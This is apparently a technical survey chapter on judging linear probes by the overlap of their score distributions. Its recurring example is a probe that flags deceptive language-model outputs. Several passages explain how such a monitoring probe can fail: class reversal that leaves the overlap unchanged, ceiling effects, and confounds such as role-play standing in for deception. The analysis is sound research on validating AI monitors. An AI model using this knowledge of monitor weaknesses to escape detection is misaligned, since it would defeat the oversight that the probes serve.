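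The curves cross at −1.57 and 1.57. If the classes are equally common, classifying outputs between these points as honest and all others as deceptive is correct 74% of the time. The best single cut-off is correct 62% of the time, and the probe's usual cut-off at zero is correct 50% of the time.

*Affinity-based measures of medical diagnostic test accuracy* (de Carvalho et al., 2017) describes a more extreme case, which it calls the "separation trap". In its constructed example, a medical marker has values between −2 and 2 for healthy people and either between −6 and −4 or between 4 and 6 for sick people. The overlap is 0, so two cut-offs classify everyone correctly, but AUROC is 0.5.

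The Youden index shows how using one cut-off differs from using several. It is the share of deceptive examples above a given cut-off minus the share of honest ones above it. According to *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026), its maximum is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic when a higher score never makes the positive class less likely. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) equates this maximum with 1 − overlap. Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues note that the two are equal if the density curves cross only once, but not in general. In the separation trap, the maximum Youden index is 0.5, while 1 − overlap is 1.

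Statisticians disagree about whether the overlap is worth reporting for two-class problems. Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues argue that it can be more informative than the Youden index when a single cut-off does not capture the difference between the classes. Martínez-Camblor (2023), in *About the use of the overlap coefficient in the binary classification context*, argues that it adds no information. Both could be right, because 1 − overlap equals the total variation distance, which is the value the Youden index takes when a classifier may use any number of cut-offs. The overlap would then add information to the single-cut-off index but not to this more general one.

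For a probe, the choice depends on how people will use the score. A linear probe raises an alarm above a single cut-off, so if separating the classes takes two cut-offs, a small overlap overstates how well the probe works as built. A density plot shows this problem, but the overlap figure alone does not. In the plot, one curve has parts on both sides of the other.

### Reversed classes

Swapping the classes changes AUROC from a to 1 − a but leaves the overlap unchanged, because the smaller of f and g at each point is the same whichever curve belongs to which class.

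Suppose a probe has an overlap of 0.134 and an AUROC of 0.983 on its original held-out data. On a new dataset the class positions are reversed, with deceptive responses centred on −1.5 and honest ones on 1.5. The overlap is still 0.134, but AUROC falls to 0.017 and accuracy at a threshold of zero is 6.7%. The probe now flags mostly honest responses, but someone comparing only the two overlap figures would conclude that it generalises perfectly.

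Medical statisticians often treat a reversal as harmless. According to the documentation for the statistical package *ROCnReg* (2020), an AUROC below 0.5 simply means that the classification rule should be reversed. In *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability*, Zhang, Inácio and de Carvalho (2025) prefer a measure that ignores direction when researchers screen thousands of candidate markers, some of which fall with disease instead of rising. Their underlap coefficient is the area under the higher density curve at each point, which for two classes equals 2 − overlap.

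In screening, the researcher has labels and can choose the direction afterwards. A deployed monitoring probe has a fixed direction, and its users do not know which responses are deceptive. A report of a probe's overlap should therefore include either the AUROC or the two class means, which show which class scores higher.

### Changing the scale of the score

Zhang and colleagues prove that a strictly increasing, differentiable transformation of the score, such as the sigmoid, does not change the underlap, and the same follows for the overlap. The transformation stretches some parts of the axis and squeezes others, which lowers or raises both densities at a given point by the same factor. The same curve therefore remains the lower one, and the area beneath it stays the same.

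Converting logits to probabilities can change the overlap between kernel density estimates, even though it doesn't change the overlap between the true distributions. With SciPy's default bandwidth, the ten logits from the worked example give an overlap of 0.385, but converting them to probabilities before estimating the densities gives 0.357. AUROC and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic stay the same in any sample. d′ changes under a nonlinear transformation such as the sigmoid, even when computed from the true distributions.

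### Other measures of overlap

The Bhattacharyya coefficient replaces the smaller of the two densities with their geometric mean:

BC = ∫ √(f(z)·g(z)) dz

Eidous and Magableh (2024), in *On Inference of Weitzman Overlapping Coefficient in Two Weibull Distributions*, list the Bhattacharyya coefficient as the Matusita coefficient, and de Carvalho and colleagues call it the Hellinger affinity. For normal classes with equal variances, their formula simplifies to e^(−d′²/8). The coefficient is never smaller than the overlap, because the geometric mean of two numbers is at least as large as the smaller one. For equally common classes, half the overlap is exactly the lowest possible error, so half the coefficient is an upper limit on that error. The coefficient is mainly convenient because it multiplies across independent scores, so two independent scores with coefficients of 0.6 have a joint coefficient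 of 0.36.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each density is from the average of the two. In bits, it ranges from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that do not overlap. When the classes are equally common, it equals the average information a score gives about the label. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) uses the word "overlap" for 1 minus the divergence.

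These choices give quite different numbers for the same pair of curves. For normal classes with a d′ of 2, the shared area is 0.317, the Bhattacharyya coefficient is 0.607 and 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.514. Readers can compare "overlap" figures from two papers only if both papers give the formula. None of the alternatives detects reversed classes, because they all treat f and g symmetrically.

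### When every probe reaches the limit

An overlap cannot fall below 0, and accuracy and AUROC cannot rise above 1. Once several probes are close to these limits, the measures no longer distinguish between them.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) documents this for accuracy and AUROC. Wilam followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, through its training. For each of 164 elements of Python, Wilam trained a linear probe to distinguish prompts in which a word played its grammatical role from prompts in which it did not. For example, the word "for" begins a loop in one prompt and appears inside a comment in another. Wilam tested each probe on prompts built from templates that were not in its training data. Probes with shuffled labels scored 0.50, the level expected by chance.

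| Training text seen by the model | Median accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 83.9 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

The margin is the signed distance of a held-out prompt from the probe's boundary, in the probe's own units. It rose between the first two trained checkpoints for 128 of the 164 elements and fell between the last two for 149. Accuracy barely changed over the same period, and the median AUROC was 1.000 at every trained checkpoint. Something about the activations kept changing after the first trained checkpoint, but accuracy and AUROC could not show it.

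Wilam did not compute the overlap of density curves (it uses "overlap" to mean neurons that two sets have in common), but the error bound limits how large the density overlap could be. Because the two classes had equal numbers of prompts, an accuracy of 0.998 implies an overlap of at most about 0.004, and 0.999 implies at most about 0.002. Density plots for the three trained checkpoints would all show two curves with almost no shared area.

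Small samples make the ranking problem worse. With normal scores and 100 held-out examples per class, probes with a d′ of 6 and 8 would usually both make no errors at the midpoint. A researcher who picks the layer with the smallest estimated overlap would be choosing between near ties.

The margin still varies at this point, but it is not a reliable way to rank probes either. Doubling w and b doubles every logit without changing any decision at the zero cut-off. When the classes are perfectly separable, the scale of a logistic regression probe depends largely on the penalty on large weights. d′ is safer because it does not depend on scale. Even so, raising d′ from 6 to 8 reduces the lowest achievable error rate only from 0.13% to 0.003%. These figures also assume normal tails, and 100 examples per class are too few to confirm that.

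Harder examples can bring the scores back into a range where probes differ, but only if they are hard for the probe. Wilam also tried a finer distinction, between "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension (a compact way of building a list in Python). The probes scored 0.68 to 0.75 on the untrained model, but from the first trained checkpoint onwards the median was again 0.999.

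## How have researchers used these curves?

Researchers have plotted density curves of activations or probe outputs to describe how well classes separate and to choose which layer or direction to read. They could also use the curves to argue that a probe detects its intended concept, but published arguments for this tend to rely on accuracy and control experiments. It is hard to find one that cites a small overlap between a probe's logits for different classes as evidence.

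### Describing how well two classes separate

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, plots projected activations to explain why steering works for some behaviours and not for others. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push its answers towards some behaviour. Braun used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. One question in the dataset on short-sighted choices, for example, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the layer-13 activation at the answer. The steering vector is the mean activation for answers that match the behaviour minus the mean for answers that do not.

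Braun then projected 500 activations of each kind onto the line through the two averages. The two distributions were narrow and fully separate for behaviours where steering worked well, but overlapped considerably where it worked badly. Across the 36 datasets, d′ along this line had a significant rank correlation with three measures of steering success. One measure, which ranged from 3% to 50%, was the share of test questions on which steering pushed the answer the wrong way.

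Braun mainly used d′ but also computed the overlap coefficient, AUROC and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for the same projections. All three correlated significantly with d′. The overlap coefficient is one of the few published for activations along a probe-like direction, but Braun computed it from the activations that determined the direction, not from held-out ones.

Reusing the training activations can greatly inflate the separation. As an extreme case, suppose that two classes of 500 activations each are pure noise that varies equally and independently in all 4,096 dimensions. The true d′ is 0 along any line. But the two sample averages differ slightly in every dimension, and these differences add up to a distance of √(2 · 4,096/500) ≈ 4 standard deviations. Along the line through the averages, the training activations would have a d′ of about 4 and an overlap of about 0.04. The inflation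 in the thesis is probably much smaller, because real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions and each pair of Braun's activations shares a question. Some of its datasets also overlap heavily, which could not happen if noise alone produced the separation.

The same problem is worse for two other directions in the thesis. For each dataset, Braun trained a logistic regression probe and a linear discriminant (a difference of means adjusted for the spread of each class) on 1,000 activations, then plotted those same activations. The classes barely overlapped along these directions, even for behaviours that steered badly. This is unsurprising with fewer activations than dimensions, and it is weak evidence that the directions would separate new examples. The choice of direction also matters, since the d′ values along the linear discriminant did not correlate significantly with those along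 the line through the averages.

Other researchers draw curves for single neurons, with no probe at all. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, wanted to know whether the features of a sparse autoencoder respond to concepts more distinctly than a model's ordinary neurons do. For each neuron, they estimated one density per concept, such as the four topics in a dataset of news articles. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these k densities and defined the neuron's separability score as

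score = √(divergence / log₂ k)

The score is 0 when all the curves are identical and 1 when none overlap. A layer's score is the average over its neurons. Two normal classes with a d′ of 2 overlap by 0.317 and would have a score of 0.70.

In the language model Gemma-2-2B, average scores across five datasets ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for ordinary neurons and from 0.45 to 0.71 for the features of the best-scoring autoencoder. Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts how cleanly an intervention can remove one concept, measured as the drop in the model's accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. For methods that suppress only part of a neuron's range, this difference had a correlation of 0.77 with the score.

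Two details weaken these results. The correlation pools ordinary neurons with autoencoder features, so part of it may reflect a general gap between the two groups. The scoring rule also gives the maximum score of 1 to any neuron that is active for only one concept. Ordinary neurons are active on every input, but autoencoder features are inactive most of the time, so some could score 1 just because they are active on very few texts. The researchers also didn't use exact kernel density estimates for the densities in their own removal method. They used an approximation built from histograms of 2,048 bins, which they acknowledge is faster but less accurate.

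*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) applies the overlap coefficient to neurons. It computes one coefficient for every pair of languages and uses the resulting matrix to find neurons specific to certain languages. Earlier methods used only the sign of a neuron's activation, which discards most of the shape of the distribution.

### Comparing decision criteria

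The most developed use of an overlap figure is in a 2024 paper, *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*. In-context learning means putting a few labelled examples into the prompt and asking a language model to label a new text. The usual decision criterion compares the probabilities the model gives to label words such as "positive" and "negative". These probabilities often favour one label whatever the text, and earlier methods correct this by shifting or rescaling them.

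The study proposes a different criterion, Hidden Calibration, which does not use the label words. The method averages the last-layer activations of 16 example prompts per class and assigns a new prompt to the class with the nearest average. With two classes, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the difference of means, so the method is similar to a difference-of-means probe.

The overlap helps answer whether a better correction could rescue the label words. Because half the overlap is a lower bound on the error, no cut-off on the label-word direction can classify well if the two curves overlap heavily along it. The appendix describes the calculation for one pair of classes:

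1. Take the test prompts whose true label is one of the two.
2. For each prompt, subtract the probability that the criterion gives to one label from the probability it gives to the other.
3. Fit a kernel density estimate to these differences for each true class.
4. Integrate the smaller curve from −1 to 1.

The study then averages the result over all pairs of classes (three pairs for three labels, six for four). If positive and negative reviews overlapped by 0.2 and each overlapped with neutral reviews by 0.5, the average would be 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if all three pairs overlapped by 0.4, so the average alone does not show which classes a criterion fails to separate. The study also reports the overlap for each pair in one dataset.

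The overlap experiments used five datasets: restaurant reviews, laptop reviews, news topics, lines of poetry and financial news. Each prompt contained four demonstrations, and each dataset supplied 512 test examples. For GPT2-XL, the overlap was consistently high for the label-word criteria, including the corrected ones, and much lower for Hidden Calibration. For OPT-2.7B, adding demonstrations reduced the overlap for Hidden Calibration but hardly changed it for the label-word criteria. The Hidden Calibration study infers that the activations contain a separation that the label-word direction does not capture. Consistent with this, Hidden Calibration's classification scores were about 20% higher than those of the strongest competing method.

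Anyone reproducing the overlap figures would have to guess some of the settings, including the bandwidth, which the appendix does not give. With three balanced labels, each curve is estimated from about 170 examples, few enough for the bandwidth to matter. The main text describes projecting activations onto a line perpendicular to the boundary, but the appendix uses differences in probability, which lie between −1 and 1. Stopping the integral at these limits leaves out any part of the curves that extends beyond them. If a biased criterion puts most examples of both classes near 1, some of the omitted area is shared, and the calculated overlap is too low. This would make the label-word criteria look better than they are, so it is unlikely to explain their poor results.

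The study's question is separability, and the overlap figures do not rule out confounds such as the length of a review.

In the same study, the researchers also tested how well class averages computed on one dataset work on another with the same three sentiment labels, using OPT-2.7B. They measured macro-F1, a classification score that gives every class equal weight. On restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and financial news, averages from the same dataset raised this score by 37 to 39 points over the uncorrected label words. Swapping the averages between restaurant and laptop reviews still raised it by 21 and 29 points. Swapping them between either kind of review and financial news changed it by −0.4 to 9 points.

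The class averages therefore depend a good deal on the dataset, but the reason is unclear. They might reflect a confound such as food vocabulary. They might also give a good sentiment direction but put the boundary in the wrong place, because moving from reviews to financial news can shift all the activations. A density plot of the transferred scores could distinguish the two explanations. If only the boundary were wrong, the curves for positive and negative texts would both lie on the same side of the cut-off but overlap little.

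### Choosing a layer

Abdelwahab and colleagues drew kernel density estimates of probe outputs to decide which layer of a model best tracks a concept through a long text. They trained probes for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

The training data consisted of pairs of texts with matching sentence structure. The researchers took 30,000 templates of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and prompted GPT-4o to imitate each template once with the concept and once without it. For example, one template is *"I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision.* When the concept is ambition, the version with it is *"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.* The version without it is *"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.*

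GPT-4o then labelled every text again under a separate prompt, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the two labels differed. These automatic labels matched hand labels on 92–98% of a checked sample, depending on the concept. The researchers also removed pairs that named the concept outright, with words such as "ambitious" or "aspire". This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

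Researchers trained probes on every layer of seven models from the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Accuracy on short test examples did not reliably identify the best layer. For example, a probe for ambition in Llama-3-8B, using the last token's activation, scored 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

For a harder task, the researchers generated 50 stories per concept. Each story has three paragraphs of ten sentences without the concept, joined by two single sentences that contain it. The probe gave a probability after every word, based on all the text up to that point. For each layer, they pooled the stories and drew a separate curve for each of the five segments.

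By their criterion, the curves in a good layer concentrate above 0.5 for the joining sentences and below 0.5 for the paragraphs. In a bad layer, all five curves cluster around the same point or spread widely. This criterion is stricter than requiring a small overlap. If the joining sentences scored around 0.3 and the paragraphs around 0.1, the curves might hardly overlap, but the layer would fail because the probe would never detect the concept.

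The researchers give layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, with the last token's activation, as an example of a good layer for detecting ambition. When they instead used the average of all activations so far, the curves for every segment fell around the same point. By the end of the first joining sentence, ten of the eleven sentences in that average contain no ambition, so the one ambitious sentence barely changes the average.

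The researchers lined up these plots for all layers and selected the one that best tracked each concept:

| Model | Layers in model | Ambition | Investigation | Democracy | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 | 31 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 12 | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 22 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 20 | 16 | 5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 15 | 18 | 14 | 20 |
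| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 27 | 25 | 14 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The selected layers follow no obvious pattern across concepts or models. This could reflect real differences in where models represent these concepts, or several layers could be about equally good. The appendix describes the selection criterion only in words, without a number, so another reader of the same plots might pick other layers. The curves also use unequal amounts of text, with 50 sentences for each joining segment and 500 for each paragraph.

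Abdelwahab and colleagues selected a layer, then averaged its probe outputs at each word position across the 50 stories. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, the average rises above 0.5 in the joining sentences and falls below it elsewhere. But they had chosen the layer because it showed this pattern on the same stories, so the plot is likely to look better than it would on new ones. If 32 layers were equally good, and the estimated d′ of each varied independently around the true value with a standard error of 0.2, the highest estimate would exceed the true value by about 0.4 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar outputs, so the actual bias is probably smaller. Choosing the layer on 25 stories and plotting the other 25 would remove this bias.

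### Arguing that a probe detects its concept

Abdelwahab and colleagues base their argument that the models infer the four concepts on accuracy and two controls, not on the density curves. The controls address the common objection that a probe with thousands of weights might itself learn the task instead of detecting something already present in the activations.

In one control, they randomised either the labels or the input text during training and then tested the probe on the original examples. Accuracy fell to around 50% in every layer of every model. In the other, they limited the probe's capacity by training it on activations compressed with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using the labels. With 40 parameters instead of 4,096, the ambition probe still scored at least 75% in the three layers of Llama-3-8B that they tested.

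The second control is good evidence that the probe is not simply memorising examples, but neither control tests for a confound. A probe that had learned a confound would also fall to 50% after training on random labels, and 40 parameters may be enough to detect a difference in vocabulary or tone.

One of their own results suggests that vocabulary matters. At layer 0, before the model has done any processing, each token's vector is the same whatever words surround it. A probe on the last token's vector performs close to chance there, as expected, but a probe on the average of all the vectors in the text reaches 87% for ambition. That average contains no information about word order, so word choice alone can predict most of the labels.

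The ambition probe may still be valid, since people do express ambition through particular words. But GPT-4o wrote the two halves of each pair under different prompts, and the shared template constrains their structure but not their vocabulary. Some of the words that distinguish the halves may therefore be typical of GPT-4o's writing and have little to do with ambition.

The researchers conclude that the model's computation is necessary on the long stories because averaging fails there. The failure shows that averaging over a whole story dilutes the concept, but the last-token probe may still use only recent vocabulary, since a language model can carry information about recent words forward to the current token. A fairer comparison would average the layer-0 vectors of the current sentence only.

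Similarly, a probe that detected unhappiness rather than envy might do well on the envy data. The prompt for negative examples asked for texts irrelevant to the concept, so these texts may not include near misses, such as a character who is unhappy but not envious. In the five envy pairs printed in the paper, the envious characters are mostly discontented, and the texts without envy are mostly neutral or pleasant.

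The researchers acknowledge much of this. They write that subtle patterns beyond sentence structure may still reveal the label. They checked by hand that several generated texts followed their templates, but did not systematically check them all. The students who supplied the hand labels found some examples quite subjective, and the researchers do not know how much error this introduced. They also accept that the probe itself may account for part of the accuracy, because there is a continuum between "the probe learned it" and "the activations encode it".

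*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also uses random directions as a control, reporting an AUROC of about 0.5 along them and at least 0.7 along its trained directions. An arbitrary direction is therefore unlikely to separate the two classes, but the trained directions could still reflect some other difference between the test prompts and the real conversations.

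## Does a small overlap show that the probe learned the intended concept?

A small overlap is good evidence that a probe predicts the labels, but usually weak evidence that it learned the intended concept. Written out in full, the argument for the check is:

1. A probe that had learned the intended concept would separate the two classes.
2. This probe separates the two classes.
3. So this probe has probably learned the intended concept.

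The density plot supports line 2, and line 1 is true if the labels are mostly right. But the conclusion also needs a premise that the argument leaves out, namely that a probe which had learned something else would probably fail to separate the classes. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it:

odds after the plot = odds before the plot × P(small overlap | concept) / P(small overlap | confound)

Suppose a researcher thinks a probe is equally likely to have learned deception or role-play, and expects a deception probe to show a small overlap 90% of the time. If a role-play probe would show one only 10% of the time, a small overlap raises the odds that the probe learned deception to 9 to 1. If a role-play probe would show one 80% of the time, the odds rise only to 1.125 to 1, a probability of 53%.

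How strongly a small overlap favors the intended concept over a confound depends on how closely the confound follows the label. If every deceptive example and no honest one is role-play, the plot gives no evidence about which of the two the probe learned. If role-play occurs in 90% of the deceptive examples and 10% of the honest ones, a probe that responds only to role-play, even perfectly, gives a tenth of each class the scores typical of the other, so its true overlap is at least 0.2. In general, the overlap of such a probe is at least 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of each class in which the confound matches the label. In the 90% example, a true overlap of 0.05 would therefore rule out a probe that responds only to role-play, but not one that responds to both role-play and deception.

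Because of how data is collected, a confound often follows the label closely. *Excess Separability* (Florian Braun, 2026) discusses a probe for detecting whether a language model saw a text during training. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on a dataset in which the unseen texts were all newer than the seen ones, so the two sets also differed in topic and style. When both sets came from the same source, it scored only 0.540 and 0.519. The models in the second test had seen each text only once or twice, which may also have made the task harder.

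### Scores that mix the concept with a confound

In Klein's example of the scores T and T + 0.5N, where T marks the intended concept and N the confound, the 0.5 can be replaced by any weight α between 0 and 1. Every positive example then scores at least 1 under T + αN and every negative one at most α, so the two groups' scores do not overlap. With α = 0.9, adding role-play to an honest text raises its score from 0 to 0.9, close to the lowest deceptive score of 1, but the overlap is still 0.

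With noisy scores, the mixture can even look better than the pure score. Suppose α is 0.5 and both scores carry normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3:

| Score | Overlap if N matches T in 90% of examples | Overlap if N is unrelated to T |
|---|---|---|
| T + noise | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| T + 0.5N + noise | 0.052 | 0.209 |

The mixture's negative scores centre on 0 in 90% of cases and on 0.5 in the other 10%, and the curves for the two classes cross at 0.75. A negative example therefore scores above the crossing with probability 0.9 · 0.006 + 0.1 · 0.202 = 0.026. The positive class mirrors this, so the overlap is twice that, or 0.052. The confound widens the gap between the classes in 90% of cases, which reduces the overlap more than the other 10% increase it. A researcher who chose the probe with the smaller overlap on the original data would therefore choose the mixture, although it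 separates the classes much worse once role-play no longer correlates with deception.

### Why training tends to produce mixtures

A probe can rely on the confound even when the concept alone is enough to classify every example. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same boundary if trained long enough on separable data.

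Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for the confound. A typical positive example is (1, 1) and a typical negative example is (−1, −1). A boundary that uses only the concept is 1 away from each of these points, while one that weights both numbers equally is √2 ≈ 1.41 away. Both boundaries classify everything correctly, but training favors the second because it is farther from the examples.

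A few counterexamples need not change this. A positive example at (3, −1) has the wrong confound value but a strong concept signal, so it also lies 1.41 from the equally weighted boundary. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe gives the confound some weight if the confound predicts the label among the examples closest to the concept-only boundary. That weight could be small, and the proof assumes that concept and confound occupy separate coordinates of the activation.

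The probe can also give the confound a large weight. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) analyses how max-margin classifiers tend to rely on features that vary a lot. If the confound's number in the example were 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1, a max-margin probe would weight the confound three times as heavily as the concept, and the confound would supply nine tenths of every typical score. In the paper, rescaling the activations to equal variance and removing their correlations before fitting made probes substantially more robust on several benchmarks.

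### How far a confound moves accurate probes

Klein measured the effect by editing texts. The experiments used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and four pairings of a concept with a confound. For each pairing and model, Klein trained 70 standard probes that differed in layer, fitting method and settings. In the main experiments, the confound matched the label in 90% of the training examples, which is close to the natural rate in the study's biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

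The edits aimed to change only the confound. For the biographies, a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. For Amazon reviews, it added or removed negations ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend"). The restaurant reviews came with edits by human writers. Two language models then compared each pair without being told which text was the edit. Klein kept only the pairs that both models accepted, which ranged from 41% of the restaurant edits to 93% of the gender edits. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much the scores move when neither property changes.

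Klein divided the average change in score by the gap between the two class means. A shift of 1 means that editing the confound moves the score as far as changing the class would. The table gives the results for Qwen, counting only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one's, within a margin of 0.01:

| Texts | Intended concept | Confound | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Shift |
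|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11–0.22 |

Sixty-five probes separated surgeons from nurses about equally well, but changing "he" to "she" moved some probes' scores more than four times as far as others'. In the restaurant reviews, changing the customer's opinion of the food moved some "service" scores most of the way to the other class. The pattern was similar in Gemma, with gender shifts of 0.11 to 0.33. Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

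Klein measured AUROC, not the overlap of density curves, so we have to convert the result to apply it to the plot. If both classes are normally distributed with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.998 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.04, and an AUROC of 0.988 to about 0.11. If we assume only that a higher score never makes the positive class less likely, an AUROC of 0.998 puts the overlap between 0.004 and 0.063. Most people would call an overlap in that range small, and it is compatible with both a slight and a heavy dependence on gender.

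The edits are the weakest part of the study. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted Amazon edits and labelled 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, for instance because the edit had made the opinion stronger or weaker. The gender edits are much simpler, and their range hardly changed when Klein included the rejected edits.

#### The role of the training data

The shifts mostly disappeared when Klein trained the probes on data in which the confound was unrelated to the label, with the average shift within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and first person. The Amazon reviews also show that the correlation in the training data matters more than any natural link between the confound and the label. Negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person wording is equally common in both. But when Klein built training sets in which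 each confound matched the label 90% of the time, the typical shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

The restaurant reviews were a partial exception. For Qwen, accurate probes still shifted by 0.02 to 0.28 after training on uncorrelated data. The average understates how far single reviews moved, because some went up and others down. Klein attributes part of this to the angle between the directions for service and food in the activations. Their cosine is 0.65 to 0.83, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, so moving an activation along one direction also moves it along the other.

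Removing the correlation between the confound and the label can also make the plot look worse. On the restaurant reviews, Qwen's best AUROC was 0.966 when the confound matched the label in 90% of training and test examples, and 0.924 when it was unrelated to the label in both sets. For equal-variance normal classes, these figures correspond to overlaps of about 0.20 and 0.31. Someone who preferred the plot with less overlap would therefore choose the probes that depend more on food, the confound.

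Milder correlations seem to do much less harm. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on generated sentences with known sentiment, topic, tense and voice, and varied the correlation between two of these properties. The probes tracked their concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and worse beyond that. For two balanced classes, a correlation of 0.5 means that the properties match in 75% of examples. Klein's results at 70% agreement fit this fairly well. Accurate probes shifted by at most 0.14 for gender and 0.09 for either Amazon confound, although some shifted by 0.54 on the restaurant reviews. A small overlap is therefore more convincing if the researcher can show that the likely confounds are only weakly correlated with the label.

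#### Choosing between probes

Researchers could still use the overlap to rank probes if the probes that separate the classes better also depended less on the confound. Klein tested this for AUROC among the probes within 0.05 of the best. The rank correlation between AUROC and the shift ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews to +0.38 for Gemma on biographies. It was clearly negative in five of the eight combinations of model and setting, so choosing the probe with the higher AUROC often helps a little. But it was positive for both models on the biographies, and a researcher who has not measured the shift cannot tell which case applies.

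Klein also tried selection rules that need labels for the confound but no edited texts. One rule picks the probe with the highest AUROC on conflict examples, in which the confound takes the value opposite to the one that usually goes with the label, such as female surgeons and male nurses. Another looks at probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC and picks the one whose scores reveal least about the confound within each class. Klein also added "erased" probes, which remove the average difference between confound values from the activations before fitting. The table shows the shift of the chosen probe for Qwen:

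| Selection rule | Service / food | Occupation / gender | Opinion / negation | Opinion / first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ordinary AUROC | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Least information about the confound | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Highest AUROC on conflict examples | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| The same, with erased probes available | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Choosing probes by their performance on conflict examples lowered ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. This rule is useful for choosing among probes that already predict the label. But it can't validate a single probe on its own, because a probe that uses only the confound, with its sign reversed, also ranks every conflict example correctly.

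Checking that a probe responds to the intended concept isn't enough either. When Klein also made edits that changed only the opinion of the service, every accurate probe moved by about the full distance between the classes (0.84 to 1.19), including those that moved almost as far when only the opinion of the food changed.

### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, went further and trained probes without any examples of the target concept. They worked with ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was:

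1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on other images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images, half of which contain horses.

Across all 148 objects, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained without the object averaged 74%. The weights of the two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the standard probes for sinks and toilets. Visualisations suggested that the probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation.

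Some of that similarity comes from using the first probe to select the second one's training images. The false positives may also share real features with the object, as a cow shares legs and fur with a horse. But the second probe's accuracy still shows that much of what separates these classes is also present in images without the object.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where 50% is chance. This drop probably overstates how much those probes depend on the background, because pasted backgrounds look odd and could confuse the network itself. Even probes they had trained to focus on the object's outline reached only about 60% on these images.

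Some of these probes would fail the overlap check. Normal curves of equal variance overlap by 0.38 at 81% accuracy and by 0.52 at 74%, assuming equally common classes and a well-placed cut-off. This experiment shows how easily a probe can learn a confound, but Klein's experiment is better evidence about probes whose curves barely overlap.

### What a large overlap means

A large overlap shows that this probe's score does not separate these labels well. The network may still represent the concept, because several other problems produce the same plot.

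**Wrong labels.** Suppose a share e of the test labels in each class is wrong at random. Each plotted curve is then a mixture of the two true ones, and

plotted overlap = 1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − true overlap)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect probe shows an overlap of 0.2. The mislabelled examples then form a small hump under the other class's peak, and reading the texts in that hump finds them quickly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that wrong labels can also lead to a poor choice of layer and settings, since the validation data contain the same errors.

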